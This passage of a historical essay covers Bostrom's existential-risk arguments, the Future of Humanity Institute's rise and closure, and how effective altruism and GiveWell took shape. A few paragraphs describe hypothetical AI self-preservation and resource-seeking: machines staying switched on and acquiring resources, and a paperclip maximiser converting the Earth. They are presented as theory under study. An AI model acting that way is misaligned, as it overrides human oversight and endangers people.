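Bostrom also ranked the bangs roughly by probability, though he offered the order only as a basis for discussion. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, then nuclear war, then the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone turns it off. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth. His example was a machine told to solve a mathematical problem that turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. So in 2002 Bostrom, like Yudkowsky two years earlier, was more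 worried about nanotechnology than about AI.

Scholars in the humanities have criticized the definition. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom set the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", so that mass suffering across the planet falls into a lesser category. Bostrom had written that calling a disaster endurable did not make it acceptable, and he gave a decade of Nazi-style rule as an example of something horrible but endurable. His definition also covers some permanent disasters that people survive. But he described the worst wars and plagues in history as "mere ripples" from the point of view of the whole species, which understandably offended people. The category of crunches also depends on his transhumanism, because someone who thinks human beings are fine as they are might not regard staying human as a catastrophe.

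### How much a delay would cost

Bostrom's second argument appeared in the journal *Utilitas* in 2003 under the title "Astronomical Waste". He pointed out that stars were burning with nobody using their energy, and tried to estimate how many lives that energy could support. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology, a civilisation might get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star. He assumed that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. The number of minds that could run at once is then

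10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each of them lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means the loss of 10³⁸ lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so that is roughly 10²⁹ lives per second. Bostrom also did the calculation for people with ordinary bodies. With 10¹⁰ of them around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would still mean the loss of more than ten trillion lives.

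This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Bostrom concluded the opposite, because a civilisation that destroys itself never settles the stars at all. The comparison can be put in simple terms. Suppose that a successful civilisation lasts T years and produces the same value in each of them. A delay of d years then costs at most a share d/T of the total, while raising the chance of success by Δp adds Δp of the total to what we can expect. The extra safety is worth the delay as long as

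d < Δp × T

One percent of a billion years is 10 million years. Since galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom reasoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. He wrote that for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be priority number "one, two, three and four". Yudkowsky's 2000 plan, by contrast, had treated delay itself as a danger.

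The result depends on counting people who might never exist. Bostrom also considered the view that we have obligations only to people who are alive now or will exist anyway. On that view, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people, which would be terrible but comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. Speed might also matter a lot, because people alive today could benefit from settling space only if doctors could stop ageing before they died. Bostrom saw no good reason to put the chance of such breakthroughs in our lifetime below about 1%, so anyone who held this view would have to balance speed against safety.

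The argument estimates how much a small reduction in risk would be worth, but it also leaves open the practical questions of how to achieve one and how to tell whether it has worked. An institute that studied these risks was one way to start.

According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later writers who use the paper's title usually mean the value lost by never settling space, or by settling it badly, rather than by delay. Ough uses the paper to explain why Bostrom's staff found Oxford's paperwork so hard to bear, since any delay wastes value. This is an odd use of the paper, because Bostrom argues in it that a small gain in safety would be worth millions of years of delay, although the staff could have answered that the paperwork was holding up their safety work.

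### The donor and the dinner

In 2005 James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, to set up a school for research on the problems of the 21st century. Part of the money paid for the Future of Humanity Institute, at first for three years. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, his final report on the institute, Sandberg (2024) puts the school's first grant and its extensions at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, less than 2% of Martin's gift.

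In the magazine, Ough recounts as "FHI lore" that Bostrom got this money after sitting next to Martin at one of Oxford's dinners for its biggest donors and capturing his interest. In the book, Ough adds that Bostrom says there was no single turning point, and explains in a footnote that Bostrom can't remember which dinner happened when. Martin died in 2013, so only a second-hand anecdote is left.

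But the book also makes the scene more vivid. In this version, Bostrom talks earnestly about existential risk and transhumanism, and an unnamed veteran of the institute says that Martin was "blown away". Near the end of the chapter, Ough drops his caution and describes Martin as the man Bostrom had "sat next to at dinner all those years ago", as if the dinner were an established fact.

Bostrom probably had dinner with Martin, perhaps several times, but there is much less evidence that any one dinner decided the matter. The two may already have met, and the philosopher Julian Savulescu had told Bostrom that Martin wanted to fund research on the future. Bostrom then took his case to the university's fundraising office. Sandberg doesn't mention a dinner when he explains how the institute began. He stresses that Martin spoke up for it on visits to Oxford and already believed this was a "make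 or break century".

Sandberg also prints a page from the notebook of Heather Bradshaw-Martin, who worked at Savulescu's ethics centre and helped set up the institute. She used the page to try out names for it. Ough credits the name to Bostrom alone, but Sandberg says that Bostrom and Bradshaw-Martin chose it together. Her part is easy to leave out when the story is about a philosopher charming a millionaire.

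### From better brains to dangerous machines

One of Bostrom's first hires was Anders Sandberg, a fellow Swede and Extropian with a doctorate in computational neuroscience. He interviewed in July 2005, impressed the panel with his neuroscience and his web design skills, and started work the following January. His report is a participant's account, which he warns is neither unbiased nor complete, but it cites old web pages and newsletters that readers can check.

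The institute aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects", according to its first website in October 2005. In practice it mainly studied human enhancement, the use of drugs, genetics or other technology to improve people's abilities. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was part of an EU-funded programme on enhancement, in which the Oxford researchers worked on improving memory and thinking.

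In a well-known 2006 paper, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" for people who think it would be bad to raise some human ability, such as intelligence. They should ask whether lowering it would be good. If they think any change in either direction would be bad, they need to explain why the present level is the best one. Otherwise they may be biased in favour of how things are.

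Money partly determined these choices. The institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they had to win academic grants and write papers that other academics would recognise. Sandberg quotes someone at the institute who explained on LessWrong that, without enough private donations, they had to "chase academic funding pots" and do some less relevant work. Between November 2005 and July 2007, the institute's researchers published 40 journal papers and five books.

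The institute also claims some credit for starting the blog Overcoming Bias. Sandberg lists the blog's launch among the institute's early outreach work, and Ough writes that institute staff co-founded it. Other histories credit Robin Hanson, who was a research associate of the institute at the time, so the accounts are compatible. But the institute's version makes the institute seem more responsible for the rationalist community's origins.

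Catastrophic risk became more prominent in 2008, when Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. The book covered dangers including asteroids, nuclear war, totalitarianism and nanotechnology. Yudkowsky wrote two of its chapters, one about the biases that distort people's judgement of such risks and one about AI, and spoke at the institute's conference on the subject that year. He had no degree, and publishing with a university press was a considerable change from posting on blogs and mailing lists. He and Bostrom had known each other's work since their time on the Extropians' list, as the book version of Ough's story makes clear, although the magazine version says that an institute workshop brought together "hitherto disparate thinkers" such as Yudkowsky.

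In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk, and the chapter on AI kept growing until it became a book of its own, *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute held its first AI conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind gave a talk and an early draft of Bostrom's manuscript circulated. It hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey in 2011 and 2012 to work on technical AI safety. Meanwhile, the work on enhancement was coming to an end. Sandberg says this was because AI and existential risk looked more urgent and philosophers had settled into fixed positions on enhancement.

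Later accounts tend to date the institute's interest in AI back to its founding. Burden describes the institute, founded in 2005, as focusing on existential threats from advanced AI, among other questions. Sandberg writes in one place that AI was a major focus from the earliest days, and in another that it was not yet a core part of the academic research before 2009. The staff probably talked about AI from the start but published mostly on other things.

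Bostrom's academic papers on AI made the online community's existing ideas more formal. In 2012 he set out the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Yudkowsky had reached a similar view about ten years earlier. Bostrom also argued that machines with very different goals would pursue some of the same things, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with nearly any task.

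Bostrom had illustrated the danger in 2003 with a machine that makes paperclips and eventually turns the Earth into paperclip factories. Asking for only a million paperclips might not remove the danger, Burden explains, because the machine can never be completely sure that it has counted them correctly and might convert the planet into equipment for checking. Both examples assume a machine that pursues its goal without limit. Some researchers, including Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, now doubt that AI will be built that way. Baum told Ough that AI seemed to be developing into many systems rather than one that takes over the world.

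Ord, who also co-founded the charity Giving What We Can, stayed at the institute until it closed. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist from the Extropians' list, also stayed until the end. Ough calls him an "early hire", but Sandberg says Drexler arrived in 2011, six years after the founding. Bostrom gave most people contracts of two or three years and renewed only about 30% of them.

### Why it closed

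At its largest, just before the pandemic, the institute had around 40 staff and a cramped office full of whiteboards. In 2018 it received £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, which it was part of, stopped it from hiring and raising money, and much of the grant was never spent. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher there, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who wanted his computer back. The institute closed on 16 April.

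Many of the staff blamed Oxford. One administrator, Carrick Flynn, needed 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it, and colleagues began to use "the Oxford" as a unit for that amount of work. Jan Kulveit, who had led a Covid forecasting project, had an offer of funding to extend it worldwide, but the university found the grant too complicated to accept. Flynn wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it" in the comments on Pablo's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), an EA Forum post about Sandberg's report.

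Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disagreed in the same discussion. He had helped run the institute for four years from 2011, and he thought the largest single cause was probably Bostrom's "garden variety incompetence" in managing relations with the faculty. When he arrived, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him monthly and found that nearly everything the institute wanted was possible if it followed the proper process. The administrator later worked on Easter Monday to help a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport without the right visa. Ó hÉigeartaigh left years before the freeze, and he acknowledged that by the time it came, relations may have been too bad to repair this way.

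Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the institute's programme for young researchers, made similar criticisms when he resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, also sent to staff and some of the institute's allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter eventually reached the faculty, though he had not sent it there. Bostrom called it well-meant but "a bit of a facepalm", and thought it had set the institute back by about a year. Under the heading "Where we failed" in his report, Sandberg concedes much of the same criticism, saying that the institute had not put enough effort into university politics.

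Another former member, Carla Cremer, told Ough that a good part of the research was low quality, and that it treated AI, disease and climate change as separate risks when the same institutions and incentives often produce them.

In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, after learning that the critic Émile P. Torres had found it and was likely to make it public. Bostrom, then 23, had written that black people were "more stupid than whites" and that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He had also used a racial slur to show how he expected others to hear it. He said he had apologised within 24 hours. In his new apology he called the email disgusting, but added that he was not an expert on whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups. Torres and others took the email and the new apology as evidence that longtermism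 was a form of eugenics, and some of Bostrom's colleagues disliked the apology. Oxford suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

Bostrom says the university told him, when he asked, that the email had nothing to do with the closure. Neither the email nor Cotton-Barratt's letter can have caused the freeze, which came before both. A commenter on *FHI has shut down yesterday*, whom Oxford had consulted about the institute's future before the scandal, described relations as "already highly dysfunctional". The email may still have reduced support for the institute when it most needed it.

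In its public statement on closing the institute, Oxford said only that it regularly reviews how it organises research and that it recognised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field". Bostrom reports that officials told him they lacked the capacity to manage it. The head of the faculty declined to speak to Ough, so most of the detailed criticism of the institute comes from people who worked there. Paperwork is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional centre in the same faculty, stayed open longer.

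Some philosophers were pleased that the institute closed. In the comments on *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, readers joked until the philosopher David Wallace pointed out that people there usually responded to closures with sympathy. Within four months, Oxford announced a new laboratory in the Faculty of Philosophy for "big-picture thinking" about the future of AI.

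## How did careful giving become a movement called effective altruism?

In November 1971, after a cyclone and a civil war in East Bengal, at least nine million refugees needed food, shelter and medical care. Keeping them alive for a year would cost about £464 million, and the rest of the world had given about £65 million. Britain's share was less than £15 million, while it had already spent £275 million on developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, used these figures to argue that people in rich countries were behaving wrongly. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

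1. Suffering and death from a lack of food, shelter or medical care are bad.
2. Anyone who can prevent something bad ought to do so, unless it would cost something of comparable moral importance.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving away money they would otherwise spend on things that matter much less.
4. They therefore ought to give the money, and it is wrong for them to keep it.

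Singer illustrates the second premise with a drowning child. A passer-by ought to wade into the pond, because muddy clothes are trivial compared with a child's death. In later versions, the rescuer has more to lose. In the EA Forum's history, the rescuer ruins a nice suit, and in The Tablet's *Should you save a child in danger?* (2026), a review of a book about the argument, the rescuer is on the way to a job interview. According to the review, people ask Singer about the pond so often that he compares it to fans demanding "Satisfaction" from the Rolling Stones.

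At full strength, the second premise would require people to keep giving until giving another pound would hurt them or their dependants as much as it helped a refugee. Singer needed only a weaker version, in which people must prevent very bad things when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Even this version rules out buying new clothes to look well dressed while other people starve.

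Under this premise, neither distance nor other people's failure to help reduces a person's obligation. Singer considered someone who reasons that if everybody gave £5 the refugees would have enough, so nobody has to give more than £5. He replied that the conclusion would hold if everybody did give £5, but they won't. A bystander is just as obliged to rescue the child when others around the pond do nothing.

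Some philosophers worried that people would ignore such a demanding moral code. Singer answered that what people are willing to do depends heavily on what those around them do and expect. Where people consider a rich man very generous for giving 5% of his income, a proposal to give half sounds absurd. Another objection is that few people ever come across a drowning child, but poverty is constant, so a fairer comparison would be an endless row of ponds with a child drowning in each. The weaker premise partly accounts for this, since small sacrifices can add up to a significant one, but it doesn't specify exactly when someone may stop giving.

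### GiveWell and the choice of charity

The third premise is a claim about charities, which Singer discussed only briefly in 1972. He thought expert observers could direct aid to a refugee in Bengal almost as effectively as a donor could help someone nearby. The founders of GiveWell tried to find out which charities could do this.

According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, eight friends who worked in finance researched charities in their spare time. They found little public information on whether programmes worked, and private foundations refused to share what they had learned. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman explains in The Standard's guide that people who rated charities at the time tended to look at overheads and executives' pay. Donors can't tell from either figure whether a charity has helped anyone.

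Two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs in 2007, raised $300,000 from former colleagues and began working on GiveWell full time. They had been blogging since December 2006 without giving their surnames. In April Karnofsky (2007) revealed who they were, now that he had left his hedge fund and no longer had to fear that "total idiots" would connect the fund with the project.

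Late that year, GiveWell's founders promoted it on blogs and forums while posing as unconnected users, according to the *Timeline of effective altruism*. The New York Times reported in January 2008 that the board had punished one of them. The episode was embarrassing for an organization that had built its case on openness, and *Our Story* leaves it out.

### Utilitarians find one another on Felicifia

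Felicifia took its name from Jeremy Bentham's "felicific calculus", a scheme for adding up pleasures and pains. Seth Baum, who later worked on catastrophic risk, began it as a personal blog in 2006 and soon opened it to other writers. Activity had died down by August 2008, when he asked users what to do next. Ryan Carey and Sasha Cooper then built a new forum.

The *Timeline of Felicifia* dates the new forum to October 2008, with a question mark. Carey's profile supports this date, since it shows that he joined on 5 October 2008. So does *Drawing my adminsitrative role at Felicifia to a close* (Carey, 2012), in which he looked back on "an excellent four years".

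The users discussed earning to give, the welfare of wild animals, and whether to donate now or later, according to the EA Forum's entry on the site. One user, Edward Miller, suggested choosing causes by their "utility, attainability, and obscurity". About four years later Karnofsky wrote about a similar test, which effective altruists now call importance, tractability and neglectedness.

In January 2010 Jacy Reese Anthis, then in high school, asked the Felicifia forum which careers would do the most good. As Anthis recalls, the answers fell into three groups: earning to give, working directly on a problem, and building a movement. Advisers in Oxford soon offered students much the same choice. Toby Ord and William MacAskill both used the forum and could have picked up ideas there, but the resemblance alone doesn't show who learned from whom.

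### Giving What We Can

As an undergraduate, Ord often argued about ethics with his friends, who asked why he didn't give all his money to people starving in Africa. They meant to show that his position was absurd, but over time he began to think it was a good question. The charity's history page dates his decision to give to 2009, but he had been thinking about it for much longer. In a talk that Giving What We Can (2019) quotes, he says he decided in 2006 to set up an organisation because people had asked to join him. He contacted Singer in 2007, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026), a Turkish newspaper article. Ord remembers MacAskill, whom he met later, as "a really kindred spirit" who made the project move much faster.

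Ord expected to earn about £1.5 million before he retired, and thought he could give away £1 million by continuing to live like a student. In 2007 he used an estimate of £24 to cure one person of blindness, at which £1 million would cure about 42,000 people. By the launch he was counting years of healthy life instead. Philanthropy Impact's *Academic leads 'giving revolution' by pledging £1m of future earnings to charity* reports that he compared the cost of saving a year of healthy life in Britain, about £30,000, with as little as £2 through the best programmes in poor countries. At the lower price, £1 million would save 500,000 years.

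The £2 figure now looks very optimistic for what donors can usually achieve. GiveWell's estimates, as given in the University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges* (2022), imply that $8.6 million spent on malaria nets would save about 2,000 lives, or one life for $4,300. If each person saved lives another 50 healthy years, each of those years costs $86. Ord had other diseases in mind, so the figures are not directly comparable. But his argument needed only a large gap, and even at $86 per healthy year, a donor can do hundreds of times more good abroad than at the British price.

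The society launched at Balliol College. That night, Cherwell's *Oxford academic promises £1m to charity* printed the pledge, which committed members to giving at least a tenth of their earnings until retirement to whichever organisations could best use it to "fight poverty in the developing world". Ord gave £10,000 he had set aside as a student to Alan Fenwick, whose organisation treated neglected tropical diseases. By 2020 he had given £126,128, or 26.6% of his earnings so far, according to Matthews (2020) in *This man has donated at least 10% of his salary to charity*. He hoped to give two thirds over his whole career.

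A public pledge to give a tenth was a practical response to Singer's point about expectations, because ten per cent seems less absurd to someone who can see a list of people already giving it. Singer had argued that giving is a duty. The society's members at first tried describing it both as an obligation and as an opportunity, but they soon changed how they presented it. MacAskill (2019) reports in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* that "opportunity" persuaded far more people. Many members still felt obliged. In a 2017 survey of effective altruists, 56.5% chose "moral duty" or "obligation" and 37.7% chose "opportunity". Anyone could take part, so these figures are only a rough guide.

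### Twenty-three people, or thirty?

Jeff Kaufman, an early member of the movement, writes that the first 30 people joined Giving What We Can in November 2009. Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026) gives the number as 23.

On its tenth anniversary, the organisation said it had launched with 23 members, and Ord gives the same number in his talk. Philanthropy Impact's report on the launch lists Singer, Ord, Ord's wife and "twenty others", which also makes 23. When membership reached 5,000, MacAskill remarked that this was 217 times as many as at the launch, which again implies about 23.

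Kaufman may have counted everyone who joined that month. Ord remembers sitting at his dining table after the launch, sending forms to people who wanted to join. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, became the 43rd member in 2010, and the total after a year was 64. These numbers are consistent with 30 members by the end of November, but 30 is not the number of founding members.

Sources also differ on the founding date. The university's article gives December, but the charity celebrated its tenth anniversary on 14 November 2019, and REF's *Giving What We Can*, a case study that Oxford submitted for a national assessment of research, gives November.

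Accounts of the 23 people have also changed. Infobae describes a meeting in Oxford of philosophers, economists, doctors and students. Takvim adds lawyers, and a Greek article on madata.gr says all 23 were philosophers. They were not all philosophers, since Ord's wife, Bernadette Young, was training as a doctor. They also didn't all sign together at a meeting, because Singer and the philosopher Thomas Pogge had agreed before the launch.

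### From donations to careers

MacAskill and Benjamin Todd, a student at Oxford, were wondering what to do with their careers. The usual advice to people who wanted to do good was to become a teacher, a doctor or a charity worker, and the two men couldn't find anyone who had compared the alternatives. In February 2011 they gave a lecture on their early ideas. 80,000 Hours, which they later founded, says several people in the audience decided to change their plans completely and some asked the speakers to start an organisation. Its name is the number of hours in a working life of 40 years, at 50 weeks a year and 40 hours a week.

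The project became much broader when it moved from money to work, because a pledge covers only a tenth of someone's income, while career advice covers most of what they do. Singer had already applied his argument to work in 1972, when he wrote that people ought to be "working full time" to relieve great suffering. The Oxford group turned this idea into a service for students. In its early years, the service strongly encouraged earning to give, which people had discussed on Felicifia.

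The organisation began as a part-time project with almost no money. Todd recalls that its first office was a balcony over a college dining hall where about 200 people ate at every meal. The team then worked from a library canteen for about three months before finding a tiny room behind an estate agent's. When an early donor came to see the room, he first asked whether it was legal.

Accounts date the founding of 80,000 Hours to four different months of 2011. The earliest is February, the month of the lecture. The EA Forum's entry on the organisation gives July, MacAskill's website gives October, and Kaufman gives November for the launch. There may be no single correct date, because the organisation grew out of a lecture. It probably took its name near the end of this period, since MacAskill recalls that the team was still called High Impact Careers on 13 October.

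### A name for a legal entity

By August 2011 the Oxford groups wanted to employ staff, so they needed to register a charity to contain both. They also had no good word for the people they hoped to attract. In *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*, MacAskill quotes an email he sent on 13 October asking for a name for "someone who pursues a high impact lifestyle". People were saying "do-gooder", or "super-hardcore do-gooder" as a joke, and he thought the term "sucks".

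In November the directors decided to hold a vote on a name. The organiser, who signed as Tom, found that most suggestions combined a word for goodness with a word for doing as much of it as possible. He drew up three lists. The first had nine words for a kind of person, including altruist, utilitarian, humanist and "benetarian". The second had nine adjectives, such as hardcore, rational, evidence-based and effective. The third had seven words for a group. Taking one word from each list gave 567 possible names, including the Hardcore Do-gooder Alliance.

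Nine of the fifteen shortlisted names contained "altruist" or "altruism". Only two, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Effective Utilitarian Community, contained "effective". MacAskill preferred "effective altruism", Michelle Hutchinson preferred "rational altruism", and people from Leverage Research, a Californian group, liked "strategic altruism". The Centre for Effective Altruism won clearly.

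Participants fondly remember some of the rejected names, including the Federation for Effective Altruism Research (FEAR) and the Society for the Progress of Empathetic Consequentialism Through Reasoned Evaluation (SPECTRE, like the villains in James Bond). A commenter on MacAskill's post remembers proposing the Institute for the Development of Effective Altruism and coming second with it. That name is not among the fifteen MacAskill listed, so the list may be incomplete or the commenter may be misremembering.

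MacAskill's later account also differs from his first. In 2014 he dated the vote to 5 December and said his list of seventeen voters might be incomplete. In 2019 he wrote that seventeen people had "coined" the term on 3 December, and listed the same names without that warning. The old emails support his first date. Tom had asked for ideas by nine on Sunday evening and promised to send a shortlist afterwards. If he meant that weekend, the vote probably took place on Monday the 5th, not Saturday the 3rd. The EA Forum's history now repeats the number seventeen, also without the warning.

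The voters wanted a name for a legal entity that the public would hardly see, and had not planned to name a movement. MacAskill thought "effective altruism" was too abstract to catch on. Mark Lee and Geoff Anders disagreed, and he admits they were right.

The term "effective altruism" had caught on within the movement by early 2013. Someone opened a Reddit forum called "EffectiveAltruism" in September 2012, ten months after another user had opened one called "smartgiving". Ruairí Donnelly started a Facebook group for effective altruists that November. In February 2013 Kaufman added a note to *A Name for a Movement?* saying that the community seemed to have settled on the term. MacAskill gives much of the credit for establishing it to a TED talk that Singer recorded in March 2013 and TED published in May, though the talk probably did more to spread the name among people who had never heard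 of the movement.

Effective altruism had no official definition when it was named. The Centre later defined it as using evidence and reason to benefit others, but left out Singer's claim that people are obliged to give, so someone can reject that claim and still be an effective altruist. MacAskill reports that in a 2015 survey, 80% of the movement's leaders had opposed including any requirement to make sacrifices. Singer continued to write about the movement in terms of what an ethical life requires.

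### People who had used the words before

In January 2003 someone called Anand created an "EffectiveAltruism" page on the wiki of SL4, Yudkowsky's old mailing list. It compared giving $1,000 to an AIDS charity with using the money in a way that helped humanity more, even if it felt less satisfying. Anand thought the best known example of the second was work towards the Singularity. The page had both the name and the central idea of the later movement, but applied the idea to a cause that the founders of Giving What We Can left out of their pledge.

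Yudkowsky used "effective altruist" in a blog post in 2007. He wrote that an effective altruist had to think with the part of the brain that handles "unexciting inky zeroes on paper", and not only the part that pities an oil-soaked bird. When one reader argued that MacAskill had been unfair to Yudkowsky's institute, Yudkowsky said he was proud of having used the phrase once, but that saying he had coined it might give him "too much credit". Ord read LessWrong, so he could have seen the post, but Yudkowsky thought it more likely that Ord had not remembered the phrase.

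In an online discussion in 2014, Anthis made the stronger claim that people on Felicifia had used "effective altruism" before the vote, though less often than "strategic altruism". Another participant searched for examples with Google and found none on the site from before 2012. To check the method, they searched for "suffering" and found results from 2007. They couldn't use the forum's own search engine because it ignored both "effective" and "altruism" as too common. One person who had voted in Oxford didn't remember anyone there saying that the term was already in use.

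Anthis conceded that he could be wrong. He has since written that in those years he suggested a new academic field of "effective altruistic studies", which a search for "effective altruism" would miss. Some Felicifia users may well have combined the two words in conversation, but there is no good evidence that the site had adopted them as a name. Both are ordinary words, and several people could have combined them independently. The Oxford vote mattered because organisations then used the name until other people did too.

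### When did it start, and who founded it?

Many journalists credit the movement to the Oxford philosophers. Time's 2022 article *Inside the Growing Movement to Do the Most Good Possible* says MacAskill "co-founded a movement", and Mounk also calls him a cofounder in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*. Matthews, who has taken the pledge, names Ord, MacAskill and Singer. The Standard gives a fairer account, which mentions GiveWell before the Oxford philosophers and calls the movement decentralised.

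MacAskill and Ord helped found the organisations that gave the movement its pledge and its name, but LessWrong and GiveWell had readers who shared many of its ideas before Giving What We Can existed. Muehlhauser, of the Singularity Institute, objected when the Centre claimed that effective altruism had grown mainly out of Giving What We Can.

The movement's original purpose also looks different depending on who is counted as a founder. Singer told AP, in *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement*, that it began with a focus on people in extreme poverty. The original pledge had that focus, but the Singularity Institute, which Anthis counts among the movement's four sources, did not.

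Anthis has called himself a co-founder in the past, but now hesitates to use the word for anyone. In his view, a company may have one to three founders, whereas a movement usually depends on many people. His own list of founders contains some mistakes, which other records can correct:

| Groups | Anthis's founders and dates | Other records |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute and LessWrong | Yudkowsky and others, 2000 and 2006 | LessWrong opened in 2009; Hanson started Overcoming Bias in 2006 |
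| GiveWell and Good Ventures | Partners from 2014, as GiveWell Labs | GiveWell Labs began in 2011; GiveWell announced the partnership in 2012 |
| Felicifia | Baum, Carey and Cooper, 2008 | Baum started the first site in 2006; Carey and Cooper started the second in 2008 |
| Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours | MacAskill and Ord, 2009 and 2011 | Ord, Young and MacAskill started the first; Todd and MacAskill started the second |

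These mistakes don't weaken his case that several groups converged between 2008 and 2012. He asks readers to share the credit more widely, but his essay leaves out Young and Todd. Press accounts often omit Young too, although Giving What We Can names her as one of the three people who launched it.

Anthis also writes that dozens of people had worked full time on research and community-building since before 2012. They can't have been at the two Oxford charities, because Giving What We Can's *Our history* says that volunteers ran the organisation until the summer of 2012, and 80,000 Hours hired its first full-time team that year. His claim is plausible only if he counts the staff of GiveWell and the Singularity Institute, many of whom would not have called their work effective altruism at the time.

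Kaufman dates the movement by when people began to gather around its ideas, which avoids the problem of identifying founders. He thinks it formed gradually, from no movement at the beginning of 2008 to a complete one by 2012. He gives little weight to the dates when organisations began, because the oldest ones became part of effective altruism later. He partly counts Felicifia's discussions in 2009 and the pledge that November, which he doesn't count fully because it was only about poverty. In December 2010 LessWrong held a contest for the best explanation of efficient charity, which the blogger Scott Alexander won. Kaufman thinks this looks very much like a movement, since several people were working to put shared ideas into a form that would spread. He is certain the movement existed by March 2012, because by then he was asking what to call it.

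The curve reflects Kaufman's judgement, and someone who gave more weight to GiveWell's early readers could reasonably start it sooner. But it fits the long gap after Singer's essay better than an account centred on founders does. Students read Singer's argument for 37 years before Ord's pledge gave the ones who were convinced something to join. MacAskill thinks the pledge made many more people take Singer seriously, and suggests this may be because it presented giving as an opportunity.

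## How did the charity evaluators come to take AI risk seriously?

GiveWell's founders first heard about the dangers of AI in 2007, the year they started the organisation, according to Karnofsky's 2016 account in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. He was meeting people including Michael Vassar, a future president of the Singularity Institute, and Carl Shulman, who had once lost as the gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's game about the sealed AI. They introduced him to Yudkowsky's ideas and to Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste". Karnofsky liked their way of arguing and read Overcoming Bias for pleasure, but they did not seem to him mainly interested in altruism. When he tried their arguments on his friends, the friends generally found them "crazy in a way that's hard to refute".

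Early in 2009, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute explained GiveWell to Yudkowsky in a LessWrong comment, as a reader of Kaufman's *When Did EA Start?* (2023) pointed out. At the end of 2010, Roko Mijic ran a contest on efficient charity with a $100 prize. Scott Alexander won, and the other entrants included Jonah Sinick, a mathematician who had found both GiveWell and LessWrong through friends. Brian Tomasik, a friend from college, told Sinick about GiveWell in 2007. Dario Amodei, a friend from high school, later recommended it again, and in 2010 Tomasik told Sinick about Alexander's LessWrong posts. Sinick joined GiveWell's staff in 2012.

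GiveWell credited its popularity on LessWrong to a few people, among them Vassar, Salamon, Shulman and Sinick. One LessWrong reader had suspected GiveWell's founders of acting out of self-interest, but gave them the benefit of the doubt because they had kept going for so long.

### An argument about tiny probabilities

GiveWell's readers kept asking what it thought of the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky answered in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (June 2010). He believed AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and thought it a shame that so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think donating to the institute was a good use of money. He planned to attend that year's Summit and said he was open to changing his mind.

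In the comments, Paul Crowley asked whether even the best charity for people alive today could compete with one that slightly reduced existential risk. Karnofsky agreed that, taken literally, it was hard to see how it could. But he saw an "enormous gulf" between that and the conclusion that donors should support existential risk charities, because none of the projects he had heard about seemed to have a real chance of helping. Giving to them only because the stakes were so high would mean falling for "Pascal's Mugging". The term came from the institute's own circle and describes a trap in which someone promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying for.

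Nick Beckstead, a graduate student in philosophy, compared the problem to voting. In some American states, a single vote has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and nobody thinks voters there are victims of a mugging. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million of the 7 billion people then alive, on average. An effort with a 1 in 10 million chance of achieving that cut would be worth

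70,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 7 lives

It would lower the risk of extinction by only 1 in a billion. Beckstead could not prove that a lifetime of donations would do as much, but found it plausible.

Karnofsky replied that he objected to having no grounds for any figure, not to small probabilities. He would pay to prevent a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures. He also noted that the arguments for existential risk charities would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the plan or the people carrying it out. Beckstead answered that one can know a probability is at least 1 in 1,000 without knowing exactly what it is. That is true, but it helps only if someone can defend the lower limit, and Karnofsky said he could not put the institute's chance of success above any threshold.

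### The bomb and the map

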